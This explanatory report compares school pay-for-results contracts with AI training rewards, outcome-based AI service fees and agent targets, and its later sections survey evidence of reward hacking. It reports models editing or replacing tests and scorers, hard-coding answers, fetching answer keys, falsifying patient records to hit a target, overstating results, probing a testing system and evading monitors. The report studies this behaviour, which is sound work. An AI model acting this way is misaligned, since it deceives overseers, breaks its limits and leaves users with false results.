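Pay for percentile may not be necessary, however. In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) compared it in Tanzania with a simpler scheme that paid teachers for each skill level a pupil reached. Both raised scores, and the simpler scheme was more cost-effective. Because it had several thresholds at different levels, almost every child was close to one, which may explain why teachers did not neglect the weakest pupils.

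### Contracts for tutoring and social services

American school districts have returned to performance contracts in recent years, mainly for tutoring. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting promotes a model in which part of the tutoring company's price depends on pupils' results and the rest is paid regardless. The district also has duties, such as ensuring that pupils attend an agreed minimum number of sessions. Agreeing on attendance in advance should prevent disputes like the one over lost lessons in OEO's contracts. The evaluation that the Center described in 2026 left unclear whether the payment terms themselves help children learn.

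The evidence from a recent British contract is more favourable. *Alternate Strategies for Incomplete Public Contracting*, by De Gruyter, Patouna and Carter, examines housing support for vulnerable adults in Kirklees, in northern England. Until 2019 the council paid nine charities a monthly fee based on the number of clients they expected. It then signed a single contract with an investor-owned company, which it paid a set sum for each result, such as a client keeping a home for 12 months. The company hired eight of the nine charities.

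De Gruyter and colleagues matched 721 people from the new scheme with people of similar age, past benefits and work history from the old one. Under the new contract, 26.9 percent went 18 months without housing benefits, compared with 20.8 percent under the old one. Within two years, 38.2 percent found work, compared with 32 percent. The new scheme cost £3,236 a person and the old one £4,856, in 2024 prices.

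These findings come from tax and benefit records, not from the evidence the company submitted to get paid, so the company could not have improved them by exaggerating its claims. But nobody assigned clients to the two contracts at random, and the later clients were looking for work as the economy recovered from the pandemic. De Gruyter and colleagues accept that the recovery may explain some of the rise in employment. Clients' earnings and days in work showed no statistically significant improvement. The saving per person is also hard to interpret, because the new scheme cost more in total and served about twice as many people, some of whom may have needed less help.

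Kirklees may also have done better than average. De Gruyter and colleagues cite a 2025 review of many such contracts by Bel and colleagues, which found that linking pay to performance had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. The results were weaker in complex social services like the one in Kirklees.

### What separates the schemes that worked

Low stakes or independent examiners alone did not stop schemes from going wrong. Kenya's prizes were modest, but teachers still put their extra effort into test preparation. England's inspectors were independent of the schools, but they had to test reading from a book the school had chosen.

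It mattered more whether someone could raise the measure without doing the job. An English teacher could raise it with one short book. The Indian tests were harder to game because they included questions that required understanding, and the Rwandan tests were harder to game because they were new. In Kirklees the measure was often close to the goal. A client who has kept a home for a year has achieved much of what the council wanted, whereas a child who knows 50 test words may know few others. The council also audited every result before paying.

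The Kirklees contract put the risk on people who could bear it. The company covered the charities' full costs whether or not it earned its fees, so caseworkers' wages did not depend on their clients' results. The council still suspended payment by results during the pandemic and went back to paying for services, much as OEO did in the Bronx.

Paying for results, even well-measured ones, can't help people who don't know how to do better. In Rwanda teachers could turn up more often, and in India they gave extra classes and more practice. Nashville's teachers were probably already doing most of what they knew how to do. OEO's firms had far more money at stake than any of these teachers, but the firms' pupils still gained no more than the control groups. This is what we would expect if the firms had a strong incentive to teach better but didn't know how.

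## How are AI systems paid or rewarded for measured outcomes?

A school contractor was a company that could spend its fee or go bankrupt without one. An AI system has no bank account, so "paying an AI for results" usually means one of three other things. It can mean the reward used in training, which is only a score. A company that sells the finished system may charge an *outcome-based fee*, a price for each result, such as a resolved customer query. A business that uses an agent may give it a target, such as a monthly profit, and a budget for reaching it. Some writers have also proposed paying AI systems themselves, for instance by giving them money to direct as they choose in return for cooperating with their developers. That is still a proposal, and none of the products described below works that way.

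### One step of training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then carry out *post-training*, which AI Engineer's *Post-training* describes as changing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that selected behaviour becomes more likely. The RLHF Book distinguishes training on human preferences, in which a second model often stands in for people's judgement, from a newer method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines whether an attempt succeeded. The check may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. For software, it may be a *unit test*, which runs a piece of code and compares the output with the correct one.

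Suppose a developer wants a model to write code that counts the days between two dates, and the unit test tries three pairs of dates. One training step could go like this:

1. The model writes eight versions of the code, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. The test gives a version a reward of 1 if all three answers are right and 0 otherwise. Two versions pass.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward, 2/8 = 0.25, from each version's reward. The two that passed get +0.75 and the six that failed get −0.25.
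4. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly, making the choices in the passing versions more likely and those in the failing versions less likely.

In symbols, if *r* is a version's reward, *r̄* the average reward and *p* the probability that the model would write that version, then:

change in parameters = step size × sum over the eight versions of (*r* − *r̄*) × ∇ log *p*

The last term, ∇ log *p*, is the direction of parameter change that raises that version's probability fastest. Training then moves to another task and repeats the process many times. The model doesn't receive or keep anything, and it may or may not come to want high scores as a firm wants its fee.

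The unit test checks only a version's answers, not how it produced them. Code that stored the three expected answers would get the same +0.75 as code that worked for every date, and training would strengthen both. Dorsett's coached pupils in Texarkana likewise got credit for correct answers regardless of how they had learned them.

The step also leaves the model unchanged when all eight versions pass or all eight fail, because every reward then equals the average. The model learns most from tasks it sometimes gets right, much as firm E could earn most from pupils close to the guaranteed gain. This is less of a problem in training than in schools, because the developer can supply easier tasks until the model is ready for the hard ones.

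In training, the developer chooses how to measure the model's performance and usually does the measuring too. A high training score earns the developer nothing until someone buys the model, so the developer has good reason to find and fix a faulty measure. That reason is weaker if the developer is also paid according to the same measure.

### What counts as a resolution

Several large vendors now charge businesses outcome-based fees for AI customer-service agents. When an agent can't help a customer, it can *escalate* the conversation by passing it to a human employee. The vendors generally charge only for conversations that the agent resolves without escalating, but their definitions of a resolution differ.

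| Vendor | Price per resolution | Does silence count? | Who or what decides? | If the customer comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Yes, after an answer | Fin's software, from the customer's replies | Fin removes the charge if it is the same conversation |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | Yes, after 72 hours | Fixed rules | The charge stands, and a second is possible |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | Yes, after two hours, or ten minutes by voice | Fixed rules | The stated rules include no credit |
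| Zendesk | By negotiation | Only if a language model approves | A language model that reads the conversation | The stated rules include no credit |

The AI agent Fin is made by a company of the same name, formerly Intercom. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company charges when a customer confirms that an answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for anything more. It calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges for it even if the customer left frustrated. It does not charge if the agent's last message was a question, or if the agent detects the frustration and escalates. If a customer asks for a human, but the business has set the agent to collect some information first and the customer stops replying without supplying it, the company counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

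HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* sets a stricter deadline. HubSpot counts a resolution 72 hours after the customer's last message if the agent has either given an answer based on the business's own material or carried out an action, such as a password reset, and the customer hasn't asked for a human. A later complaint doesn't cancel the charge. If the customer replies to an old email thread after the 72 hours, the conversation reopens and HubSpot can charge a second fee. HubSpot presents this as payment for separate issues, but a customer might also write back because the first answer didn't work. In that case, Fin would cancel the first charge, while HubSpot would keep it. HubSpot's price is lower, however, at $0.50, a fee it introduced on April 14, 2026.

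Salesforce's advertising is more generous than its billing rules. When Salesforce (2026) launched its Help Agent in June, it promised no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy." Prasad Raje, a senior vice president there, later gave Martin the formal conditions for a charge (*Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*). The customer and the agent must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. The customer must also either finish without escalating or leave explicitly positive feedback. The business therefore pays $2 for a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so. When Martin asked about someone who closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next."

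Zendesk does the most to distinguish customers who stop replying because they are satisfied from those who stop replying unsatisfied. Since May 18, 2026, it has used a language model to read each silent conversation after 72 hours and judge whether the agent resolved the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified," but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained." The model can detect that an agent answered the wrong question, but the text doesn't show whether a promised refund arrived. Zendesk also runs the check that determines its own income, although businesses can see the reason for each classification.

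A good argument for counting silence as a resolution is that customers who get what they need often leave without saying so. Fergal Reid, who leads AI at Fin, told the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that confirmed resolutions are roughly 30 to 40 percent as common as silent ones. If there are 35 confirmed resolutions for every 100 silent ones, a vendor that could charge only for the confirmed ones would need to charge about $3.80 each to earn what it now earns by charging $0.99 for both kinds. It would also have a strong reason to pester customers for confirmation.

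Some of these agents also screen sales prospects for a fee. Fin charges $9.99 for each prospect it classifies as meeting the business's criteria and $0.99 for each one it classifies as not meeting them, so the vendor earns about ten times as much from a doubtful case if the answer is yes. HubSpot's customer agent counts a resolution whether it marks the lead as qualified, partially qualified or not qualified, so the fee gives HubSpot no reason to favour one answer. But HubSpot's separate prospecting agent costs $1 for each lead it recommends, whether or not the lead buys anything.

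Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin on September 10 (Salesforce, 2026), so a business choosing between Fin and the Help Agent is now comparing two definitions from the same company.

### A bill for 1,000 conversations

The table shows how much assumed resolutions could add to a bill for 1,000 conversations at Fin's price of $0.99 each. If 300 customers ask for a human or for more help that the agent can't give, Fin charges nothing for those conversations and bills the other 700, for a total of $693. The number of customers among those 700 who simply gave up is also an assumption, so the table includes several values.

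| Assumed number who gave up | Really resolved | Fee for real resolutions | Overpayment | Cost per real resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | $693.00 | $0 | $0.99 |
| 50 | 650 | $643.50 | $49.50 | $1.07 |
| 100 | 600 | $594.00 | $99.00 | $1.16 |
| 200 | 500 | $495.00 | $198.00 | $1.39 |

If customers gave up in 100 of the 700 cases billed as resolved, the bill is one-sixth, or 16.7 percent, higher than the correct amount. In general, if a share *s* of the billed resolutions are false, the bill exceeds the correct amount by *s*/(1 − *s*). Here *s* is 1/7.

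Fin's credit rule would remove $39.60 in charges if 40 of the 100 customers later returned to the same conversation. The charge would remain for customers who telephoned the business instead or never came back.

Zendesk's check would also reduce it, but would cost the vendor some revenue. Suppose the language model catches 80 of the 100 customers who gave up and wrongly rejects 30 of the 600 real resolutions. Zendesk would then bill for 590 conversations, including 20 false resolutions, and would not be paid for the 30 real ones it rejected.

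The business may still be better off paying per resolution than paying per conversation, the usual alternative. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation and $2 per Help Agent resolution. If the agent resolved 70 percent of 1,000 conversations, the rate Salesforce reports on its own help site, the business would pay $2,000 per-conversation pricing or $1,400 under per-resolution pricing. Even if 100 of those 700 resolutions were false, each real one would cost $2.33 under per-resolution pricing, compared with $3.33 under per-conversation pricing.

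A stable error rate isn't much of a problem either. A business that knows one in seven resolutions is false can treat $1.16 as the price of a real one and decide whether the agent is worth it. But if the vendor can increase the number of false resolutions, the business can't rely on last year's error rate to judge this year's bill.

Estimating the error takes extra work, such as asking a sample of silent customers whether they got what they needed. One Fin customer, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), warned that silence wasn't a safe sign of success and asked the company to report how many people get in touch again. The writer added that even customers who confirm a resolution may later find that it didn't work. The company has marked the request as released.

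### From the fee to the model

The $0.99 fee can affect how the model behaves even though none of it is paid to the model, because the vendor may train the model on the measure it bills by or use that measure to choose between models.

Fin does something close to both. Reid told Chain of Thought that his team built a "resolution model" to imitate the signals real customers give about whether an answer resolved their query. Its score is one part of the training reward. Other parts cover things like answer length and the number of bullet points, and other language models supply some of the grades. Fin's language models aren't trained directly on live results, but the separate model that finds relevant help articles learns heavily from customers' real confirmations.

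In March 2026 Fin's maker introduced Apex 1.0, its own model for writing the answers. VentureBeat reports that the company trained it by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, which included training it to distinguish resolved issues from cases where the customer was still frustrated. Businesses still paid $0.99 per resolution. Apex resolved 73.1 percent of issues in the company's tests, compared with 71.1 percent for the best general-purpose models it tried. Fin was handling about two million conversations a week, so a gain of two percentage points would add about 40,000 resolutions and $40,000 in fees each week.

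Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes a gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 percent. This adds 70 fees of $0.99, or $69.30, to every 1,000 conversations. All 70 of those customers may have got better help, but the rate alone can't show how many got what they needed.

Choosing between finished models can have the same effect as training. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, Fin's current model helps 600, while 100 give up and 300 escalate. A new model helps 590 and makes escalation a little less obvious, so 130 give up and 280 escalate. The new model is worse for customers, but because those who give up count as billable resolutions, it produces 720 of them instead of 700 and earns the vendor another $19.80. A vendor that looked only at billed resolutions would choose the new model, even if no one intended to mislead customers.

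Reid is aware of this danger, which he calls building a "deflection machine." When his team tests a new model on live conversations, it checks that silent resolutions have gone up and confirmed ones haven't gone down. In the example, if 30 percent of the customers who got help say so, confirmations would fall from 180 to 177 per 1,000. A test with 10,000 conversations for each model would miss this, because chance typically produces a difference of about five per 1,000. With 750,000 for each model, the typical chance difference is only 0.6 per 1,000. Fin has run a test with 1.5 million conversations in total, so it could detect such a change, but a small vendor probably couldn't.

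Confirmations are better evidence than silence, but they also depend on things other than the quality of the answer. Reid's team found that slower replies almost always led to more resolutions, including confirmed ones, although it had expected faster replies to please customers. Reid suggested that customers may think the agent has done more work when replies are slower. A vendor that trained or selected only for confirmations could therefore raise its score by adding a delay.

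Fin advertises that its newer model, Apex 2.0, produces 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0. That is a stricter measure than the one it bills by, which also includes resolutions where the customer stopped replying.

### Agents with a budget and a target

A business can also measure an agent's results without paying anyone for them. Suppose the owner of an online shop gives an agent $1,000 and tells it to make as much profit as it can in a month. The agent can order stock, set prices and answer buyers. The owner keeps the profit and can check it against the bank statement. At the end of the month, the agent's parameters are the same whether the shop made $500 or lost everything. The profit target is an instruction to the agent, and it becomes a training reward only if a developer uses the results to train the model.

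The choice of target still matters. If the owner asks for sales instead of profit, the agent could buy 100 mugs at $10 each and sell them at $8, for $800 in sales and a $200 loss. Profit is a better target, but a month's profit leaves out costs that come later. An agent that refused every refund would look profitable until the buyers complained to their banks. If the agent also keeps the accounts, the owner needs the bank statement to check them.

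The owner's target may also differ from the outcome the vendor is paid for. Fin can recommend products to shoppers, and the shop may want it to sell as much as possible. The vendor earns $0.99 if the shopper asks for no further help, whether or not they buy anything. The vendor therefore has less reason than the shop to care about the sale, or to push customers into buying things they don't want.

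### The parties in school and AI contracts

The roles in the school contracts correspond to different parties in each arrangement.

| School contract | Training reward | Outcome-based fee | Target for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| District, which wants real learning | Developer | Business buying the service | Business running the agent |
| Contractor, which does the work | Model in training | Vendor, through its agent | Agent |
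| Pupils | People who will use the model | Customers with queries | Business's own customers |
| Payment test | Automatic check | Definition of a billable outcome | Profit or sales figure |
| Testing contractor | Usually the developer | Usually the vendor | Business, or the agent if it keeps the accounts |

The outcome-based fee is the closest match to school performance contracting, because the vendor is a firm that earns money from a high score. But the service vendors define and count their own billable results, so their measures are more like OEO's interim tests, which the contractors wrote themselves, than its standardised tests.

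A business today can check more than OEO could because it has a record of each conversation, and Salesforce offers to settle disputes with full transcripts. OEO had no similar record of what happened in its test rooms. However, a transcript can show only whether the vendor applied its definition correctly. If the definition counts silence as success, the business will lose a dispute over the charge for a customer who gave up.

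A vendor also usually collects its full fee when a customer disappears after an answer, leaving no evidence of whether it helped, so the vendor has little financial reason to find out. Under England's Revised Code, by contrast, a school earned nothing for an absent child.

Like the school contracts, the AI fees cover results that would have happened anyway. The business still pays $0.99 when a customer could have found the answer on its help page in a minute. To find out what the agent adds, the business would need a control group of customers who used the help page or spoke to an employee instead.

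A developer that both trains and sells a model appears twice in the table. It is in the district's position during training, when it wants a check that rewards real skill. Once it charges by the result, it moves to the contractor's position and gains from any result that meets the definition of success. A vendor like Fin can write that definition, train a model to meet it and charge customers for the results.

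## Do AI systems game the measures they are scored on?

Many AI systems do engage in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way their designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early program that was supposed to finish a virtual boat race but went round in circles collecting bonuses. Unlike that program, which had no information about what a race was, today's language models can usually explain what the user wanted, yet some of them still cheat.

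Most of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark score, unlike a training reward, does not change the model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, therefore treats cheating on a benchmark as a sign that cheating earned reward in training.

### Answers known in advance

Dorsett's pupils in Texarkana had learned answers before the test. A language model can do the same without anyone intending it, because developers train it on vast amounts of internet text that includes many benchmark questions and their solutions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can repair real faults in public software, but the programmers' own repairs are public too. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that contamination of the training data and flaws in the tests had made this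 benchmark a poor measure of the strongest models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. Rogero cites a check in which Cursor, a programming tools company, had a second AI model review 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a related benchmark. The second model judged that 63 percent of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution. On a different benchmark, Anthropic found 18 attempts by an earlier Claude model to recover the answer key, two of which succeeded.

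A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a fault should normally use the fix, so looking things up during a test isn't always cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, counts it as cheating when the information goes beyond what the test intended and would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. By that definition, fetching a repair written after the fault was reported is cheating, because nobody fixing the fault at the time could have found it.

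The score then overstates how well the agent would handle a new fault. But subtracting 63 percent of the successes would not correct it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks unaided.

### Code written for the visible tests

On an ordinary benchmark, it is often hard to tell whether a model wrote code to do the job or only to pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by altering the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. If the instructions asked for a program that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. A program that followed the instructions would fail, so any model that passed must have cheated.

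In the main experiments, the models were told not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the instructions. When one expected answer was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the tasks involving a large software project, but only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from all other cases, or interfered with how the test compared answers.

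The wording of the instructions made a much larger difference on short problems than on large projects. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest wording and 1 percent under the strictest. The loosest wording told the model both to follow the instructions and to pass every test, which was impossible, so some of those passes look more like a choice between two orders than like cheating. But the conflicting orders can't fully explain the high rate, because it stayed above 85 percent when Zhong and colleagues dropped the demand to pass every test. On the large projects, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

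These figures show how models behave when honest work cannot succeed, and they are probably higher than the rate of cheating in ordinary work. The UK government's AI Security Institute once ran such a test by accident. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that no model could solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model they were testing wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system.

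A program can also pass every test legitimately and still be poor work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real programming tasks. They often wrote working code that the project could not use as it stood, because it lacked proper tests, was badly formatted or was of low general quality.

For a larger study, METR (2026) asked people who maintain software projects to review AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. They would have rejected between half and two-thirds of it, depending on the model, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. But they also rejected 32 percent of the human repairs that METR had mixed in, which were known to be good, so they were about half to three-quarters as likely to accept a model's test-passing code as to accept good human code. Like the scores on the Texas state test, the models' scores reflected real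 ability but overstated it.

### Interfering with the scorer

A software agent can sometimes alter how its work is scored, because the scoring program may run on the same computer. Dorsett could coach its pupils but could not alter the marking.

In 2025 METR found OpenAI's model o3 gaming its scores in several ways. One task was to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the time correctly. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always gave full marks.

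On METR's main set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of these it eventually cheated in every run. METR thought this might be because the model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, but those tasks may also have been harder. A single figure for how often a model cheats is therefore of little use unless the tasks resemble the work the model will do.

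METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, on a task where the model had proposed cheating in 16 of 20 runs. With "Please do not cheat" added, the count was still 16. It was 19 when the model was asked to use only the methods the task's designer had intended, and 14 when it was asked not to reward hack. With so few runs, chance could explain most of these differences, but the model proposed cheating in most runs under every instruction. The strictest wording in the ImpossibleBench study may have worked better because it gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and report the fault, but o3 still cheated in a third of those tasks.

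The cheating was not caused by ignorance of what the user wanted. After one of the cheats, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR's human testers could earn more money for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

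When a model cheats often enough, its score becomes almost useless. METR (2026) ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated:

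| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving them out removed the evidence from several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate had an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure. The Texarkana district had faced the same difficulty with the scores of pupils who had been coached.

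### Working for the grader

A language model that scores another model's work in training may have its own quirks. Rogero describes how OpenAI built a grading model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the grader turned out to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained on its scores began to mention goblins. This was harmless and required no plan to deceive anyone, but it shows how easily a model can learn from a grader's mistake.

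OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a more deliberate behavior, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. The company reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also ran an experiment on o3. The researchers trained the model further to give it beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader preferred, then set tasks in which these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and versions from later in its training did so more. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the experiment shows what o3 did with knowledge of its grader but not how often a model acquires that knowledge by itself.

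Models can also find weaknesses in a scoring procedure without any such help. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports an experiment with four training scenarios, each with an exploitable weakness. The models learned to exploit the weakness in all four during ordinary reinforcement learning, although nobody had told them to cheat.

### Agents under pressure to hit a target

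A business usually gives an agent its target only as an instruction. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such an instruction is enough to make an agent break rules. Each of its 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare and drug trials, gives the agent rules to follow, a performance target, and a way to reach the target by breaking the rules.

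In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a drug trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the records qualified. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would pass the check. It described this as correcting errors in the data, though nothing suggested the data had any.

Each scenario had one version whose instructions mentioned the target and why it mattered, and another whose instructions demanded that the agent reach it. The table shows the share of runs in which a panel of AI judges found a deliberate violation, for five of the 12 models in the benchmark's 2026 edition.

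| Model | Target mentioned | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Averaged over all 12 models, the violation rate was about 29 percent when the instructions mentioned the target and 33 percent when they demanded it. Mentioning a target without ordering an agent to succeed "at all costs" would therefore reduce violations only a little. Each model had about 40 runs under each type of instruction, so small differences, such as the three runs separating GPT-5.5's two figures, mean little. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, but Li and colleagues calculated that it might still fail in up to 9 percent of scenarios of this kind.

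Because both versions of every scenario included a target, the experiment can't show how much of the misconduct the target caused. Li and colleagues also deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would falsify records in a real hospital.

The judges were language models, and their verdicts mostly agreed. Some of the tested models even judged their own conduct to be wrong when they reviewed it afterwards. The rate rose with newer models in four product families and fell in five, so newer models were not reliably better.

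### Training on sales, votes and attention

A target can also serve as a training reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, chose between competing messages, and training made the models more likely to write messages like the winning ones. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

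Training usually increased misconduct along with success. Qwen included disinformation in 5.7 percent of its election messages before training and about 7 percent afterwards. Under one of the two training methods, the share of its social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent under the same method, even though its posts became more popular. This was the only one of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct that improved.

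The paper's headline figures make these changes look larger than they are. The 57 percent rise in misleading sales pitches from Qwen was from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, or from about nine to 15 of the 1,024 products in the test. The paper's summary also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but in the detailed results the gain in votes is Llama's and the rise in disinformation is Qwen's.

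The sales results cast doubt on whether dishonesty won customers. Training increased Qwen's misleading pitches by 57 percent, but Qwen won only 50.08 percent of comparisons against its untrained version. After the same training, Llama's misleading pitches increased by only 6 percent, yet it won 56.26 percent of comparisons. Real people also preferred pitches from Llama's other trained version, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Apparently, a model can learn to sell better without lying much more, and learning to lie more doesn't always improve its sales.

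### Copying a teammate

Under England's Revised Code, teachers sent the inspector's questions to friends in other schools. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can also spread between AI agents that work in teams. Its 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too.

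Some agents may have copied an accepted cheat because they reasonably took its acceptance as proof that the rules allowed it, but most agents also copied a cheat when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. This is close to the 33 percent that cheated with no example, but the figures come from different experiments, so it is unclear how much the rejected example increased cheating.

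The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Testing agents one at a time could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a team.

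### Easy cases

A school contractor could raise its results by concentrating on pupils near the threshold, and a customer-service agent could do something similar by taking easy queries and leaving the hard ones to others. None of the experiments above can show whether agents do this, because the researchers chose each agent's task.

The closest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which found that on tasks where progress was hard to measure, agents did simpler versions of the work, justified the change to themselves and overstated what they had achieved. On tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, at least 16 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. Swapping a hard task for an easy one has the same appeal as choosing an easy pupil, but it happens within a single job, and a customer who knows what the job required may notice.

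### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what happens when a model learns to cheat during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Rogero's survey reports that the model also behaved much worse in other ways, becoming more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored it and sabotage AI safety research. Training on human preferences then removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so someone who only chatted with the model could have thought the problem was solved.

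The remedy that worked better was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. This does nothing to stop the cheating, but a model that cheats with permission is still following instructions, so training does not reward it for defying them. The developer can also see which scoring procedures are easy to cheat and fix them.

Nobody understands well why inoculation prompting works, and Rogero notes that later research found gaps in the protection. In related work, Anthropic found it hard to predict which wording would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Its researchers recommended combining the technique with other defences. A further Anthropic study in August 2026 again linked cheating in training to more serious misconduct, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

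### How much models differ

The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its cheating test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

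| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

On 1,000 tasks like these, the best model would cheat about eight times and the worst about 628 times. Cheating rates differ almost eightfold across three Google DeepMind models, so a buyer can infer little from the company's name alone. Developers can build capable agents that don't cheat often.

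The ranking also partly matches that of Li and colleagues, who tested earlier models in different situations. In their tests, a Claude model did best, and Gemini and Grok models were among the worst. This agreement suggests that both sets of tests reflect real differences in how the developers train their models.

Capability alone does not explain the differences. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, and that stronger models did not clearly do so more or less often. Other researchers disagree about the trend, and Rogero cites some studies that found stronger models cheat more and others that found they cheat less.

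Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. That may be recklessness more than an attempt to fool a scorer, but the user would have a serious complaint either way.

A low average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8 percent, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A business whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

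It is harder to know whether a low rate means that a model rarely cheats or that it rarely gets caught. It helps that Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't train on them. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it warned that a large drop in visible misconduct in later models could be a reason for more concern, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Five months later, Gray Swan detected cheating in only 1.1 percent of its runs with GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may well have made real progress, but the two organisations used different tests, so the fall in visible cheating can't show whether it has.

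When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Anthropic's models are among the best in Gray Swan's ranking, yet Anthropic said in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

### Evidence from real use

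AI agents also cheat outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, searched records of real programming sessions for cases where agents misrepresented their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and a flagrant or highly consequential case in nearly 2 percent of the sessions.

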